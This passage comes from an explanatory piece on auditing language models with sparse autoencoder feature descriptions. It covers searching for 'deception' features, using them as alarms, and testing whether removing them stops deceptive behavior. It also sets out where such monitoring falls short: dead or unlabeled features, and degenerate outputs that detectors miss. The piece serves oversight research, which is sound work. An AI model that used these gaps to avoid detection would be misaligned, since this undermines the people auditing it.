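Such descriptions are hard to check even when they look wrong. A description that mentions dogs while the model is reading a baking recipe is probably mistaken, but *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call it false, because the network could conceivably be computing something about dogs.

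### What an auditor can rely on

Suppose an auditor searches a public list of feature descriptions for the word "deception" to see whether a model has related features. If the descriptions have passed a test on new text, this is a sensible way to choose which features to inspect first. Reading a description takes little time, and experiments by Hoang and colleagues show that features selected by activation can matter as a group. Arad and colleagues' output score, which takes one run of the network per feature, could then put the features most likely to affect behavior at the top of the list.

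A phrase describing what a feature detects can also support using the feature as an alarm, because an alarm only has to respond to the right text, whether or not the network uses the feature. The auditor would still need to measure precision and recall on the kind of text the alarm will monitor.

If the search finds nothing, the auditor can't conclude that the model has no representation of deception. The descriptions may leave out much of what the features respond to, or the concept may be spread over features with unrelated labels. Some features may also be "dead", meaning they were never active in the text used to produce the descriptions. Up to 29% of features appear dead in some of Gemma 2's autoencoders. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for a sample of these features, using the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features in the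 main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in another part of the network. Most of the features they activated needed just one suitable token after the marker that opens a text.

A good description of a feature also doesn't guarantee that removing the feature will remove a behavior. Other features may compensate, as they did for the recipes, or the feature may detect deception in the model's input without affecting its output. Removing it may also do unrelated damage. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict such side effects from feature statistics that take little compute, but treats the most useful statistic as something to determine separately for each model.

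An auditor who wants to promise that removing a feature will stop a model from deceiving people has to remove it, alone and together with related features, and measure the model's behavior on varied prompts. The auditor should also test random edits of the same size and tasks that don't involve deception. The test needs a good check that the model still writes sensibly, because a model that produces gibberish will also stop deceiving people. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual detectors, which look for loops and abnormal length, did not flag some outputs whose variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.
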